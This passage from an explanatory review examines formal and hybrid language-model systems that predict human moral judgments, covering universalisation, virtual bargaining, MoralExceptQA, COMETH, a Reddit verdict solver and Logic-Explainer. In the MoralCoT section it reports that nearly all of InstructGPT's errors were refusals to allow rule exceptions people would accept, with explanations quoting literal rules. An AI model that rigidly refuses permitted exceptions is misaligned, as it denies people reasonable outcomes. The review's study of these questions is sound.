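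The fit is impressive, but it is to averages over 11 versions of one story, and the researchers don't report testing the model on stories they hadn't used to set its parameters. The best-fitting values are also specific to trolleys and families. For instance, an agent who follows the norm of putting loved ones first counts a brother as 30 strangers.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Some acts seem wrong even though they harm nobody and no harm is intended. One person who picks flowers in a public park does no noticeable damage, but an onlooker may still object, "What if everyone did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned this question into a model in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020).

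Taken literally, the question proves too much. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but becoming a dentist isn't wrong. The model therefore asks what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act, and counts only the people who would then want to. Its inputs are that number, nᵢ, and a function U(n) that gives the total welfare when n people act. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

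P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

The term U(0) − U(nᵢ) is the loss if everyone interested acts instead of no one. The parameter τ sets how strongly that loss counts, and β sets whether people lean towards approving or disapproving when there is no loss. With invented values of τ = 2 and β = −1, an act that would cause no loss if everyone interested did it has a 73% chance of approval. The chance falls to 27% for a loss of one unit and 5% for a loss of two.

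The experiments used stories about an action that is harmless if a few people do it but harmful if many do. In one, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. His using it is harmless whatever the others' reasons, but 76% of participants accepted it when the others had no interest in catching more fish, and only 44% did when the others would all have liked to use the hook but held back because they worried about the fish.

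John's neighbours might also have put people off by giving the impression of a local norm against the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues told participants in both conditions that the neighbours were committed to traditional fishing, and varied only whether widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish. Approval was 51% when it would and 93% when it wouldn't. In a further experiment, they tested whose losses matter. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits however many fishermen also used it, but the fish would die if too many did. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen were interested in using the oil. People were evidently thinking of everyone's losses, which counts against the idea, drawn from Kant, that they object to an act only when its purpose would be defeated if everyone did it.

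A further study varied the number of interested people from 0 to 19 for each participant. Over half of participants (55%) accepted John's act every time, and 18% rejected it every time. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to suffer. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula to this last group alone, which came to about 95 people because half of the 700 recruits had failed control questions. The formula fitted better with welfare estimates from a separate set of participants than with an idealised curve, scoring 609 against 621 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. Universalisation therefore describes well how some people judge these cases, but it can't be a model of the typical participant, who gave the same answer whatever the number.

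In the fishing stories, the experimenters state what happens to the fish, so participants hardly have to work out U(n). U(n) is much harder to work out for a queue that nobody respects, because each person's best move depends on what the others do, and they are all making the same calculation. *How do People Universalize?* compares simulations of this situation with people's judgments. Some simulated agents follow quick rules of thumb and others search ahead more thoroughly. They also differ in how many steps they take in reasoning about what others expect of them. The formula uses only the resulting value of U(n) and doesn't specify how to compute it.

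### Would the owner have agreed?

Someone who wants to damage a neighbour's property but can't ask first because the neighbour is away can imagine the negotiation instead, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. In the study behind the property-damage model, a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without permission. The offer ranges from $100 to $1 million, and in some versions the stranger instead threatens to kill Hank's son. The requests range from painting a mailbox blue to breaking every window in the house. Jin and colleagues include 54 of these stories in their test set. Of 60 people asked, 3% accepted breaking all the windows for $100, and 87% accepted painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save Hank's son.

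Kwon and colleagues give the model as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β × cost))),

where p is the probability that a person accepts the act and "cost" is the price of reversing the damage. β says how many dollars of offer it takes to outweigh a dollar of damage (it has nothing to do with the β in the universalisation formula). γ says how sharply opinion turns around the break-even point. The reasoning is that if the offer exceeds the damage, Hank could compensate the neighbour in full and they could share what is left, so the neighbour would probably have agreed.

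Take an offer of $1,000, with illustrative values of γ = 0.01 and β = 1:

| Cost of reversing the damage | γ(offer − β × cost) | p |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 6 | 0.998 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $1,300 | −3 | 0.05 |

If β were 2, the break-even cost would fall to $500, and p for the $400 repair would be 0.88. A high β would describe people who excuse Hank only if the neighbour gains much more than the repair costs.

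Although the formula is easy to check, its inputs are open to dispute. The price of reversing the damage makes sense for a mailbox but not for the mural, whose value to the family isn't the price of the paint. A threat to a child's life has no natural dollar value, so the modeller has to choose one. The formula also doesn't require Hank to share the money, though Jin and colleagues remark that people accept such acts more readily if he does.

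Kwon and colleagues don't report the fit of this formula separately. Given feature values supplied by people, their models matched the majority judgment in 88.1% of cases across all the rule-breaking stories, including those about queues and a summer-camp pool. The majority answered "no" in about 80% of the Hank stories, so a program that always answered "no" would match the majority in about 80% of them.

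### A network for queue-jumping

Awad and colleagues wanted to predict individual answers about cutting in line, but conditional preference networks don't represent the thinking that leads from the circumstances to the preference. Their extension, the SEP-net, has three layers. The scenario layer contains the location and the reason for cutting. The evaluation layer contains a person's estimates of the consequences, such as how much worse off the last person in line will be, or what would happen if people could always cut for this reason. The preference layer contains the verdict.

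The data came from 301 people, who judged a selection of 25 stories set in a deli, at a bathroom and at airport security. They also rated the consequences, mostly on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). The answer to the universalising question was more closely related to the verdict than any other rating. The benefit to the person cutting in line had no clear influence. Location sometimes had an effect of its own, which suggests people also apply a blunter rule at airports.

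To make a prediction, the simpler version of the network sorts each of a respondent's ratings into one of four bands. For each rating, it counts what most people in the same band said about the same story as one vote. This gives six votes, because the network leaves out the rating of the benefit to the person cutting. It predicts the answer with more votes, so four "no" votes and two "yes" votes lead it to predict "no". If the votes tie, it predicts the majority view for that location.

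Awad and colleagues tested the network on answers they had set aside, and it did slightly better than XGBoost, a strong general-purpose learning program. They left all the rival programs at default settings, so the margin may not mean much. A bigger concern is the network's reliance on lookup tables, which record what people said about each particular reason for cutting in line. The network as built has no entry for a new reason. The universalisation formula contains less detail about queues, but it can give an answer about a new lake.

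### When do people use which method?

People seem to follow rules, weigh outcomes and imagine agreements, and a theory of moral judgment should explain when they do each. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose that all three are shortcuts. Ideally, people whose interests conflict would negotiate an arrangement that benefits everyone, but that takes far too long for daily life, so they use these shortcuts to come close to the same result with less effort.

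The standard mathematical account of such a negotiation is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest *product* of gains. Suppose two people have to share ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. Each person then gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. A utilitarian maximizing the total would give all ten tokens to the second person, for $20 instead of $15, but the first person would never agree to that.

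Levine and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. People can settle on a reusable standard instead of bargaining over each case, and they can simulate the bargaining in their heads instead of actually negotiating. On this view, the property-damage formula describes an imagined bargain over a single act, and universalisation describes an imagined bargain over a rule. A flat rule such as "no cutting" takes even less effort, because people can apply it without imagining anything. The theory predicts that people will fall back on such rules when the stakes are low and think harder when they are high.

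Wu and colleagues found that people abandon general rules as the stakes rise, which supports this prediction. But *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, which fits formal models to individual participants, found that about a third consistently followed the strict rule and another third consistently used virtual bargaining, so only the remaining third's answers could reflect switching with the stakes. The opposite hypothesis, that people think harder when the stakes are low, did not fit the data. A commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that mental capacity alone can't determine which process people use, partly because habitual judgments still influence them even when they could reason further.

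Basing morality on bargaining is also awkward because the Nash solution gives less to people in a weak position, such as someone who will go hungry without a deal. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some people have almost no bargaining power and that many of us still think these people have basic rights, and they don't claim that their theory covers all of moral psychology.

### Choosing a model for a new case

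Even if the theory is right, it doesn't yet specify how a program should handle an unfamiliar story. Suppose a restaurant offers John $1,000 to fish with the new hook, and that 19 other people would like to use it but won't. With the values used above, the property-damage formula gives a probability of acceptance above 0.999 for an offer of $1,000 and no damage. Under the intention model, fishing with the hook is also acceptable, because no harm is intended. The universalisation formula gives 27% if the loss of the fish counts as one unit. Each answer follows correctly from its inputs, but they can't all be good predictions of what people would say.

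A designer could take a weighted average of moral considerations, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do when they give intention a weight of 0.8 and outcomes 0.2. But those weights suit trolley problems, and nobody has measured what they should be for overfishing a lake. The designer also couldn't ask the universalising question, "what if everyone did that?", in every case, because some acts, such as punching someone, are wrong for a more direct reason. When Levine and colleagues offered people a choice of explanations for why various acts were wrong, 77% of responses endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" for acts like overfishing, but only 29% did for unfairness.

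Many stories have no suitable formal model. Kwon and colleagues had no theory-based model for the summer-camp pool, so they used an ordinary regression instead. They say that most morally charged cases also lack such a model, and that how to select the right model automatically remains an open question. For now, a person or a language model has to decide which formula fits the story, and that decision can determine the verdict before any formal calculation.

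## How do hybrid systems predict human judgments from text?

Kwon and colleagues built hybrids that take a story in plain English and predict the share of people who would accept what the character did. A language model extracts features from the story, and a regression or a cognitive model turns them into a prediction. Every story came from one of three psychological studies, and the researchers assigned a model to each study themselves, so they didn't have to solve the problem of choosing a formula. Their results therefore show how well a hybrid can predict people's judgments once someone has decided what kind of case the story is.

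### A test made of exceptions

The stories make up MoralExceptQA (moral exception question answering), a set of 148 cases that Jin and colleagues assembled. In each one a character might break a rule, and the question is whether that would be acceptable. Older test sets cover many rules with little variation on each, but MoralExceptQA has dozens of variations on only three rules, so a program can't succeed just by recognising the topic.

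| Rule | Stories | Participants | Stories in which most people would allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | 66 | 403 | 50% |
| No interfering with someone else's property | 54 | 360 | 20% |
| No "cannonballing" into the pool | 28 | 149 | 50% |

The rules differ in how people could have learned them. Queuing norms belong to particular cultures, while many cultures share property norms. The researchers invented the pool rule, so nobody could have learned its exceptions beforehand.

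The pool rule applies at an imaginary summer camp. In some stories it protects artwork from splashes, and in others it protects an art class from noise, so different jumps are harmful. A child who is so small that she jumps quietly but still makes a big splash could ruin a painting without disturbing a class. In other stories there is no art class that day, or the class is already noisy because the children are popping paint balloons. To predict people's answers, a program has to connect these details to the purpose of the rule.

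### Psychological theory as a prompt

Jin and colleagues first tried to use psychological theory without a formal model. Chain-of-thought prompting has a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Their version, MoralCoT, takes those steps from research on how people judge rule-breaking. The model answers questions about what the rule is for, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each new question includes the model's earlier answers, and the last is whether, all things considered, breaking the rule is OK. The language model still combines the answers in an opaque way.

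MoralCoT raised InstructGPT's F1 score from 53.9 to 64.5 (out of 100) but its accuracy only from 64.4% to 66.1%. Without MoralCoT, 98.5% of InstructGPT's errors were refusals to allow an exception that people would allow. With MoralCoT, that share fell to 67%, so much of the improvement in F1 came from a better balance between wrong refusals and wrong permissions.

InstructGPT's intermediate answers were also poor. It identified the rule's purpose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 37% for random guessing. When Jin and colleagues asked it to explain its verdicts, 79% of the explanations quoted the literal rule and ignored the special circumstances. For example, it would forbid the jump even when there was no art class to disturb.

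Kwon and colleagues later ran the same prompts on GPT-4. The questions had helped a weaker model, but they lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 84.3% to 72.1%. A more generic step-by-step prompt lowered it less, to 79.6%. The researchers don't explain the drop. Perhaps a mistake about the purpose of the rule throws off every later step, whereas a model answering directly can give that question less weight.

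### Three ways to divide the work

In the hybrid systems, the language model does not produce the final verdict. Kwon and colleagues tried three designs that rely on psychological theory to different degrees.

In the design with the least theory, GPT-4 chooses the features. It reads all the stories from one study and lists the information that matters most for judging them. For the Hank stories about property damage, the list included whether the stranger had threatened Hank's son. GPT-4 also chooses a format for each feature, such as yes/no or a scale from −50 to 50. It then fills in the values for each story in a separate conversation, so that its answer to one story can't affect its answer to another. Finally, a linear regression fits weights to these values to predict the percentage of people who said yes.

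Another design asks GPT-4 to rate the features from the psychological studies, using the same format as the participants. For the pool stories, the main questions are whether the children in the art tent will be distracted, whether the art will be ruined, how much the jump helps someone else, and how much the child needed to jump. "Definitely no" becomes 1, "maybe no" 2, "maybe yes" 3 and "definitely yes" 4. A regression again finds the weight of each feature.

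To see how this produces a prediction, suppose all four questions use the scale from 1 to 4 and the regression has settled on these invented weights:

share saying yes = 0.60 − 0.10 × distraction − 0.10 × ruined art + 0.05 × help to others + 0.12 × need

In one story, the rule is meant to prevent noise, and a girl jumps in to escape a bee. GPT-4 might rate distraction at 3, ruined art at 1, help to others at 1 and need at 4. The prediction is then 0.73, close to the 70% of people who accepted the jump. If the girl had no need to jump, the need rating would be 1 and the prediction would fall to 0.37, so a reader can see that the bee added 0.36. However, a weighted sum can exceed 100%. If the jump disturbed nobody, ruined nothing, and scored 4 for both help and need, this formula would predict that 108% of people approve.

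The most theory-based design also starts from the psychologists' features, but it passes GPT-4's ratings to a cognitive model instead of a regression. It uses the property-damage formula for the Hank stories and the SEP-net for the queue stories. The pool stories have no cognitive model, so it still uses a regression for them.

Using regression weights also assumes that considerations add up, and people's judgments may not work that way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, cite experiments from the 1970s in which a person's worst deed dominated the overall judgment and good deeds only partly made up for it. In their own study, ten recent language models rated single acts and then people who had done two of those acts. Adding the two ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the people. But the models rated someone with one extreme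 virtue and one minor wrong 35 points higher than someone with two minor virtues, even though their totals were nearly equal. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. Addition is therefore a good approximation for these models, with a small but consistent error at the extremes. It is unclear whether people's judgments depart from addition in the same way, since the 25 human participants were divided on such pairs.

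### Better percentages, the same verdicts

The table gives the main results on MoralExceptQA, where a lower mean absolute error means better predictions of the percentages.

| System | F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and rates features, regression predicts | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
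| Theory chooses features, GPT-4 rates them, regression predicts | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Theory chooses features, GPT-4 rates them, cognitive model predicts | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Theory chooses features, people rate them, cognitive model predicts | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, Kwon and colleagues reported a gain of 20 points in F1 and 18 in accuracy. The gain is over the previous best system, InstructGPT with MoralCoT, and nearly all of it came from switching to GPT-4. Compared with GPT-4 alone, the best hybrids were 1.2 points higher in F1 and 0.2 points lower in accuracy. GPT-4's own F1 had a reported spread of about four points across four wordings of the prompt, so the symbolic part made no measurable difference in predicting the majority's yes or no.

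GPT-4 predicted the percentages very poorly, with a mean error of 0.29. In Jin and colleagues' results, the program that always answers "no" had an error of 0.258. That program was apparently scored as if it forecast about 50% every time, because its cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.70, and a constant forecast of 50% would get 0.69. Forecasting about 50% for every story therefore predicts the percentages slightly better than GPT-4 does. GPT-4's cross-entropy was 3.92, which suggests that it was nearly certain about stories that divided people. The hybrids' mean error was about a third of GPT-4's.

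The features may not explain the whole improvement, because the regressions learned from people's actual percentages and GPT-4 had no such training. A simple adjustment can close much of this kind of gap. The invented Model A from the earlier table of four stories predicted only 0% or 100% and had a mean error of 0.20. Replacing every 0% with 18.5% and every 100% with 79%, the actual averages for the stories in each group, lowers the error to 0.11 without changing any verdict or extracting any features. Kwon and colleagues don't report a version of GPT-4 adjusted this way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from 0.29 to 0.10 came from the features.

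They also describe fitting a regression to each study without mentioning any stories held back for testing. If they scored the regressions on the same stories they used to fit them, the reported errors are too low. The problem is worst for the pool rule, which has only 28 stories. Four features filled with random numbers would, on average, appear to explain about 15% of the variation among them. GPT-4 also read every story in the study before choosing the features, which adds to the concern.

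The accuracies also suggest that the table's rows may not cover the same stories. No system can score 84.13% on 148 stories, since 124 correct answers would give 83.8% and 125 would give 84.5%. But 106 correct answers out of 126 would give 84.13%, and the other hybrid's 83.33% and the 88.1% with human ratings fit 105 and 111 out of 126. GPT-4's score fits an average over four prompts on all 148 stories. If the hybrids were tested on 126 stories, using the features GPT-4 chose instead of the psychologists' led to only one fewer correct answer, and replacing GPT-4's ratings with people's led to five more.

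Those five stories suggest that GPT-4's ratings lack something that human ratings contain. But some of the human ratings' advantage may be artificial, because the same participants in the queue study judged whether cutting was acceptable and rated its consequences. Someone who has just condemned an act may rate its consequences as worse, in which case the ratings already contain part of the verdict. Ratings from a separate group would show how large this effect is.

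The cognitive models did no better than the regressions, even though they were meant to describe how people reach their judgments. This doesn't refute them, because a regression can adjust its weights to whatever pattern a set of stories contains, while a formula with two adjustable parameters has less freedom. Matching the regression with fewer parameters would count in the formula's favour. A better test would use new stories with larger sums of money or stranger kinds of damage, where a regression might go badly wrong, but this experiment doesn't include one.

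The hybrids' errors are easier to trace than GPT-4's, but the ratings they use still come from a language model and might change if the questions were reworded. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that several models' agreement with people on 30 moral scenarios dropped after slight changes in wording. Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone with four wordings but report only one set of predictions for each hybrid, so the effect of rephrasing the feature questions is unknown.

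### Features that are too accurate

A second experiment used the fishing stories about the powerful new hook. GPT-4 supplied the two inputs to the universalisation formula: the number of people interested in the hook and the welfare that would result if they all used it.

| System | Correlation with human judgments | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.66 | 50% | 0.44 |
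| GPT-4's features, universalisation formula | 0.92 | 100% | 0.13 |
| People's features, universalisation formula | 0.96 | 100% | 0.06 |

Here the hybrid clearly beat GPT-4 on verdicts as well as percentages. Kwon and colleagues describe GPT-4 alone as completely unresponsive to the morally relevant features. That seems too strong, because a model whose output never changed would not correlate with anything. GPT-4's accuracy of 50% and correlation of 0.66 could both occur if it gave the same verdict every time, but with slightly less confidence when more people were interested.

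This is the best evidence that a formula can add something a language model lacks, but the test favoured the hybrid. Psychologists had designed the formula for exactly this type of story, and the researchers told the program to use it. A hybrid that had to identify universalisation as the relevant idea on its own might have done much worse.

The stories state how many people can use the hook before the fish suffer, and the experimenters had worked out what total welfare should be for each number of users. GPT-4 reproduced their figures precisely, but people's estimates started to fall as the number of users approached the limit. Surprisingly, GPT-4's more accurate estimates led to worse predictions of human judgments, with an error of 0.13 against 0.06 for people's estimates.

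The reason is that the formula describes how people get from their own estimates to a judgment. Suppose the limit is seven users and six people are interested. With the correct figures, the loss is zero, and the formula predicts that 73% will accept the act, using the earlier values of τ = 2 and β = −1. If people feel that six is uncomfortably close to seven and estimate a loss of 0.3 units, the formula predicts 60%. If 60% of people do accept the act, a program that uses the correct figures is off by 13 points because it leaves out their mistaken estimate.

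It may not be a mistake. An experimenter can stipulate that exactly seven fishermen are safe, but nobody knows a real lake's limit so precisely, and people may keep a margin for error out of habit. Kwon and colleagues leave open what people are taking into account and call for more research.

They found a similar gap in the Hank stories. GPT-4's estimates of what it would cost to reverse the damage correlated strongly with the true costs, while people often guessed too high. People may again have been answering a different question, since the original property study asked 100 people how much someone would have to be paid to let the damage happen *voluntarily*, not how much repairs would cost. Jin and colleagues had found that InstructGPT estimated the cost of ordinary actions fairly well but did much worse on these stories, partly because it missed sentimental value.

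A designer could deal with the problem by asking the language model what a typical person would estimate, or by refitting the formula to the language model's own estimates. Refitting may improve the predictions, but the parameters would then partly correct for GPT-4's way of estimating instead of describing only people. The choice also depends on what the system is for, since predicting a public reaction requires the estimates people will actually make, errors included, while deciding how many hooks to allow requires knowing when the fish will die.

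### Later hybrids

All of Kwon and colleagues' results come from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. Newer language models might extract features better, but they might also predict judgments better on their own, so the gap between the hybrid system and the language model alone could grow or shrink. Rerunning the same test on newer models wouldn't settle this. Jin and colleagues designed the stories to be unlike anything in a model's training data, but they also published them, so later models may have trained on them. A fair comparison would need new stories and new participants.

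Some later work takes up the problem of choosing a formula. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest treating each way of judging, such as applying a rule or simulating a bargain, as a tool with a cost. The system should pick the tool with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the tool).

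The product of gains comes from the Nash bargaining solution. That solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's gain, because changing them multiplies every option's product by the same number. Subtracting a cost of computing from the product makes the result depend on those units. If ten people's gains were expressed in cents instead of dollars, the product would grow by a factor of 10²⁰ and any cost of computing would become negligible. The designer would have to fix the units first, and that choice would determine how often the system does more demanding reasoning.

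The experiment in the same paper used prompts instead of this formula. On 240 invented cases involving AI agents, language models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always correct but wrote the longest answers. Models told to follow rules wrote much less, and failed more often when breaking a rule would have benefited everyone. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between. But the researchers based the correct answers on what an ideal bargain would produce, so the bargaining prompt told models to apply the same standard used to grade them. The result therefore doesn't show that bargaining predicts what people say. The paper also outlines, but doesn't test, a neurosymbolic version in which a language model would write out people's interests formally and algorithms from game theory would compute the bargain.

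Another approach is to learn the formulas from data. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project to infer "algorithmic moral grammars" from people's choices in hundreds of dilemmas, their answers to values questionnaires, and their audio journals. The grammars are meant to capture both what people share and how they differ. The foundation's description includes no results.

COMETH, a system presented by Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, is closer to the design in which GPT-4 chose the features. It covers 300 short stories about six kinds of action, including stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone. The 101 participants chose between blame, support and a neutral answer. COMETH works in four steps:

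1. A language model reduces each story to its core action, such as "shoots a stranger", and a program groups stories with similar actions.
2. Within each action, another program groups stories that received similar patterns of blame and support.
3. The language model looks at these groups and proposes features that set them apart, such as "late at night", then marks which features each story has.
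4. A statistical model learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a story to a group, and predicts that group's most common judgment.

Morlat and colleagues tested three freely available language models. COMETH matched the most common human judgment in about 60% of stories on average, against about 30% for the same models alone. Random guessing among the three possible answers, though, would get 33%. The models' average is low partly because one of them often didn't return any of the permitted answers. The largest, Qwen3-Next-80B, reliably returned a permitted answer and matched people in roughly 45% of stories, so COMETH's average is about 15 points higher than that model alone. The human benchmark is also noisy, because each participant judged only 50 stories and each story therefore received about 17 judgments. In the closer cases, a different 17 people might well have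 favored a different answer.

Unlike Kwon and colleagues, they describe a test on held-out stories. They repeatedly set aside two of the 50 stories for an action, learned the weights from the rest and predicted the judgments for those two. But the features came from groups that the program had formed using human judgments, apparently including those for the stories later set aside, so some information about the answers could have leaked into the test. Forming the groups and features again each time without the held-out stories would make the test cleaner.

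Readers can inspect COMETH's weights and so find a problem in the paper's worked example. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and 59% of participants supported the farmer. The language model labelled the story as containing an "armed attacker", but the printed story includes no mention of the stranger having a weapon. The label may refer to the farmer, who was armed. If so, most readers would misunderstand the feature, and its weight can't explain why people supported him. COMETH still assigned the story to the right group, so checking only the verdict would have missed the error.

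## What does a logic solver add to a language model's moral verdict?

A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints, or proves that there are none. Its answer is certain given the constraints, unlike a regression's prediction. This makes it attractive to pair a solver with a language model, which can translate a story into constraints for the solver to process. How much the solver adds depends on those constraints, and some published systems leave it almost nothing to deduce.

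### Combining a crowd's comments

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer with the label "you're the asshole" (YTA), "not the asshole" (NTA), "everyone sucks here" (ESH) or "no assholes here" (NAH). After 18 hours, the label in the most upvoted comment becomes the official verdict. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Are You the A-hole?* that this rewards popularity, and they built a system meant to weigh reasons instead.

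In their system, GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records four yes/no values about the poster: whether they caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which give the comment two weights:

weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

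The values and weights go to Z3, a solver from Microsoft, as a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. MaxSAT puts a penalty on breaking each constraint and finds the values with the lowest total penalty. An ordinary solver looks for values that satisfy every constraint, which is impossible when commenters contradict each other. A fixed table then converts the values MaxSAT finds into a verdict.

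| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | NTA |
| Yes | Yes | Either | YTA |
| Yes | No | Yes | NAH |
| Yes | No | No | ESH |

Suppose a poster threw out a flatmate's leftovers and received three comments, with these invented weights:

| Comment | Harm | Intent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You binned her dinner to teach her a lesson." | Yes | Yes | 32 |
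| "She lost her dinner, but you really thought it was mouldy." | Yes | No | 24 |
| "You wanted to upset her, but it had gone off anyway." | No | Yes | 20 |

Setting harm to "yes" contradicts only the third comment, for a penalty of 20, while "no" contradicts the other two, for a penalty of 56. For intent, the penalty is 24 for "yes" and 52 for "no". Setting both to "yes" gives the lowest total penalty, 44, compared with 72, 80 and 108 for the other combinations, and the verdict is YTA.

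This doesn't require a solver, because adding up the weights on each side settles each question separately. The same is true of all 600 posts that Munir and colleagues analysed. Their published algorithm has no constraint linking one of the four values to another, and they confirm in an appendix that it has no hard constraints at all. The MaxSAT optimum is therefore a weighted majority vote on each question. They credit Z3 with enforcing "global coherence", but any combination of four unlinked yes/no values is coherent.

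Compared with a single weighted vote on whether the poster did harm on purpose, voting on each question separately can add YTA verdicts but never remove any. In the example, only the first comment describes harm done on purpose, and it holds less than half the weight (32 out of 76). The poster still gets YTA because one majority affirms harm and a different majority affirms intent, a pattern that philosophers call the discursive dilemma. No YTA verdicts are lost, because if comments affirming both harm and intent hold more than half the weight, both values also win their separate votes.

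Its most common change was from NTA to YTA. Munir and colleagues interpret this as a "stricter, more principled moral ground truth" that the crowd's noise had hidden. Some of the strictness may come from the voting method, though the published results don't show how much. The verdict table could be another cause. A commenter who thinks the poster was right to hurt a rude guest's feelings would choose NTA, but if GPT-5.1 records harm and intent for that comment, the table counts the comment towards YTA.

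With constraints between the values, the solver could reach verdicts that separate votes on each value could not. Suppose the comments above also favour "showed empathy" by a weight of 40 to 10, and the designer adds a hard rule that nobody who showed empathy intended the harm. The majorities for harm, intent and empathy now conflict. Rejecting empathy would add 30 to the penalty and rejecting intent would add 28, so the solver sets intent to "no" and the verdict changes to NAH. The rule is debatable, however, since people sometimes hurt someone deliberately and still feel for them. As with the formal ethical principles discussed earlier, the solver would be computing the consequences of a moral premise that a person chose.

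Two of the four verdicts, ESH and NAH, depend on how both sides of a conflict behaved, but the system's four values describe only the poster. A poster who accidentally causes harm and does nothing to repair it gets ESH ("everyone sucks here"), however well the other person behaved. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extracting a second set of values for the other party.

### What the human reviewers checked

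The system changed the verdict on 372 of the 600 posts (62%). Each original verdict was the label on the post's highest-scoring comment, though the paper calls it a majority verdict. The paper doesn't report a simple count of everyone's labels, which might also have overturned many of these verdicts. The researchers also chose posts on which commenters were sharply divided, so almost any change of method would have changed many verdicts.

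The weights are also a weaker defence against mobs than the paper claims. In its example, one expert comment with a weight of 50 is supposed to outvote ten low-quality comments with a weight of 5 each, but those ten weights also add up to 50, so the result is a tie.

The evidence that people agree with the system is that reviewers of 50 posts agreed with its verdict 86% of the time. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The reviewers didn't know Reddit's verdict or the four values behind the system's verdict, but the paper doesn't specify whether they saw that verdict before giving their own. It mentions three independent reviewers in one place and a single review per post in another.

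More importantly, the paper doesn't report how often the same reviewers agreed with Reddit, or on how many of the 50 posts the system had changed the verdict. If the two verdicts matched on most of the posts, reviewers who agreed with the system were usually agreeing with Reddit too. The 86% suggests that the system's verdicts are not bizarre, which is roughly how Munir and colleagues interpret it, but it can't show that the solver improved them.

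### Proving that an explanation holds together

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Logic-Explainer, a system in which the solver has to build a proof. The system receives a statement such as "I crushed the frog", names the norm the act violates (care, fairness, authority, sanctity, loyalty or liberty) and explains why.

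GPT-3.5 first proposes a norm and some supporting facts, then translates the facts into logical rules. The solver uses backward chaining, starting from a possible conclusion, such as "this violates care". It looks for rules that would establish that conclusion, then for rules that would establish their conditions, until it reaches the facts of the case. If it proves the norm GPT-3.5 proposed, the explanation counts as valid. If not, GPT-3.5 adds missing premises and reconsiders its choice of norm, and the solver tries again.

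One statement was "I left from the prison without checking out." GPT-3.5 first explained that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe. The proof failed because the explanation lacked a premise that leaving was an act of disobedience. In the next round, GPT-3.5 supplied seven premises, including the missing one. Only the three that the proof needed remained after the round that followed.

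Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. The F1 scores in the table measure how well each method identified the norms that human annotators chose.

| | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | F1, easy | F1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no refinement | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three rounds of refinement | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
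| People | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Refinement raised validity by about 24 points on both sets but improved the choice of norm by only 4.8 points on the easy set and 0.3 on the hard one. An explanation is valid here if the solver reaches the same conclusion as GPT-3.5, even if people would choose another norm. In each round, the model is prompted for premises that would support the current answer, so the process can complete the argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Refinement does make the arguments easier to read, since the share of valid explanations with unnecessary premises fell from 86.6% to 4.6% on the easy set.

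Even a valid proof may contain a doubtful step. In the frog example, the system's built-in rule is that physically harming an animal violates care. GPT-3.5 supplied the facts that crushing is compression, that compression is a pushing force, and that a frog is an animal. No premise connects a pushing force with physical harm. A standard prover would not match the two terms, but this solver treats terms as equivalent if their word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used) are similar enough. "Physical harm" and "pushing force" score 0.823, above the minimum of 0.5. This matching means GPT-3.5 doesn't have to use exactly the right terms every time. But the same step would count pushing a dog on a swing as physical harm, because that also applies a pushing force to an animal.

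### Screening dilemmas for training

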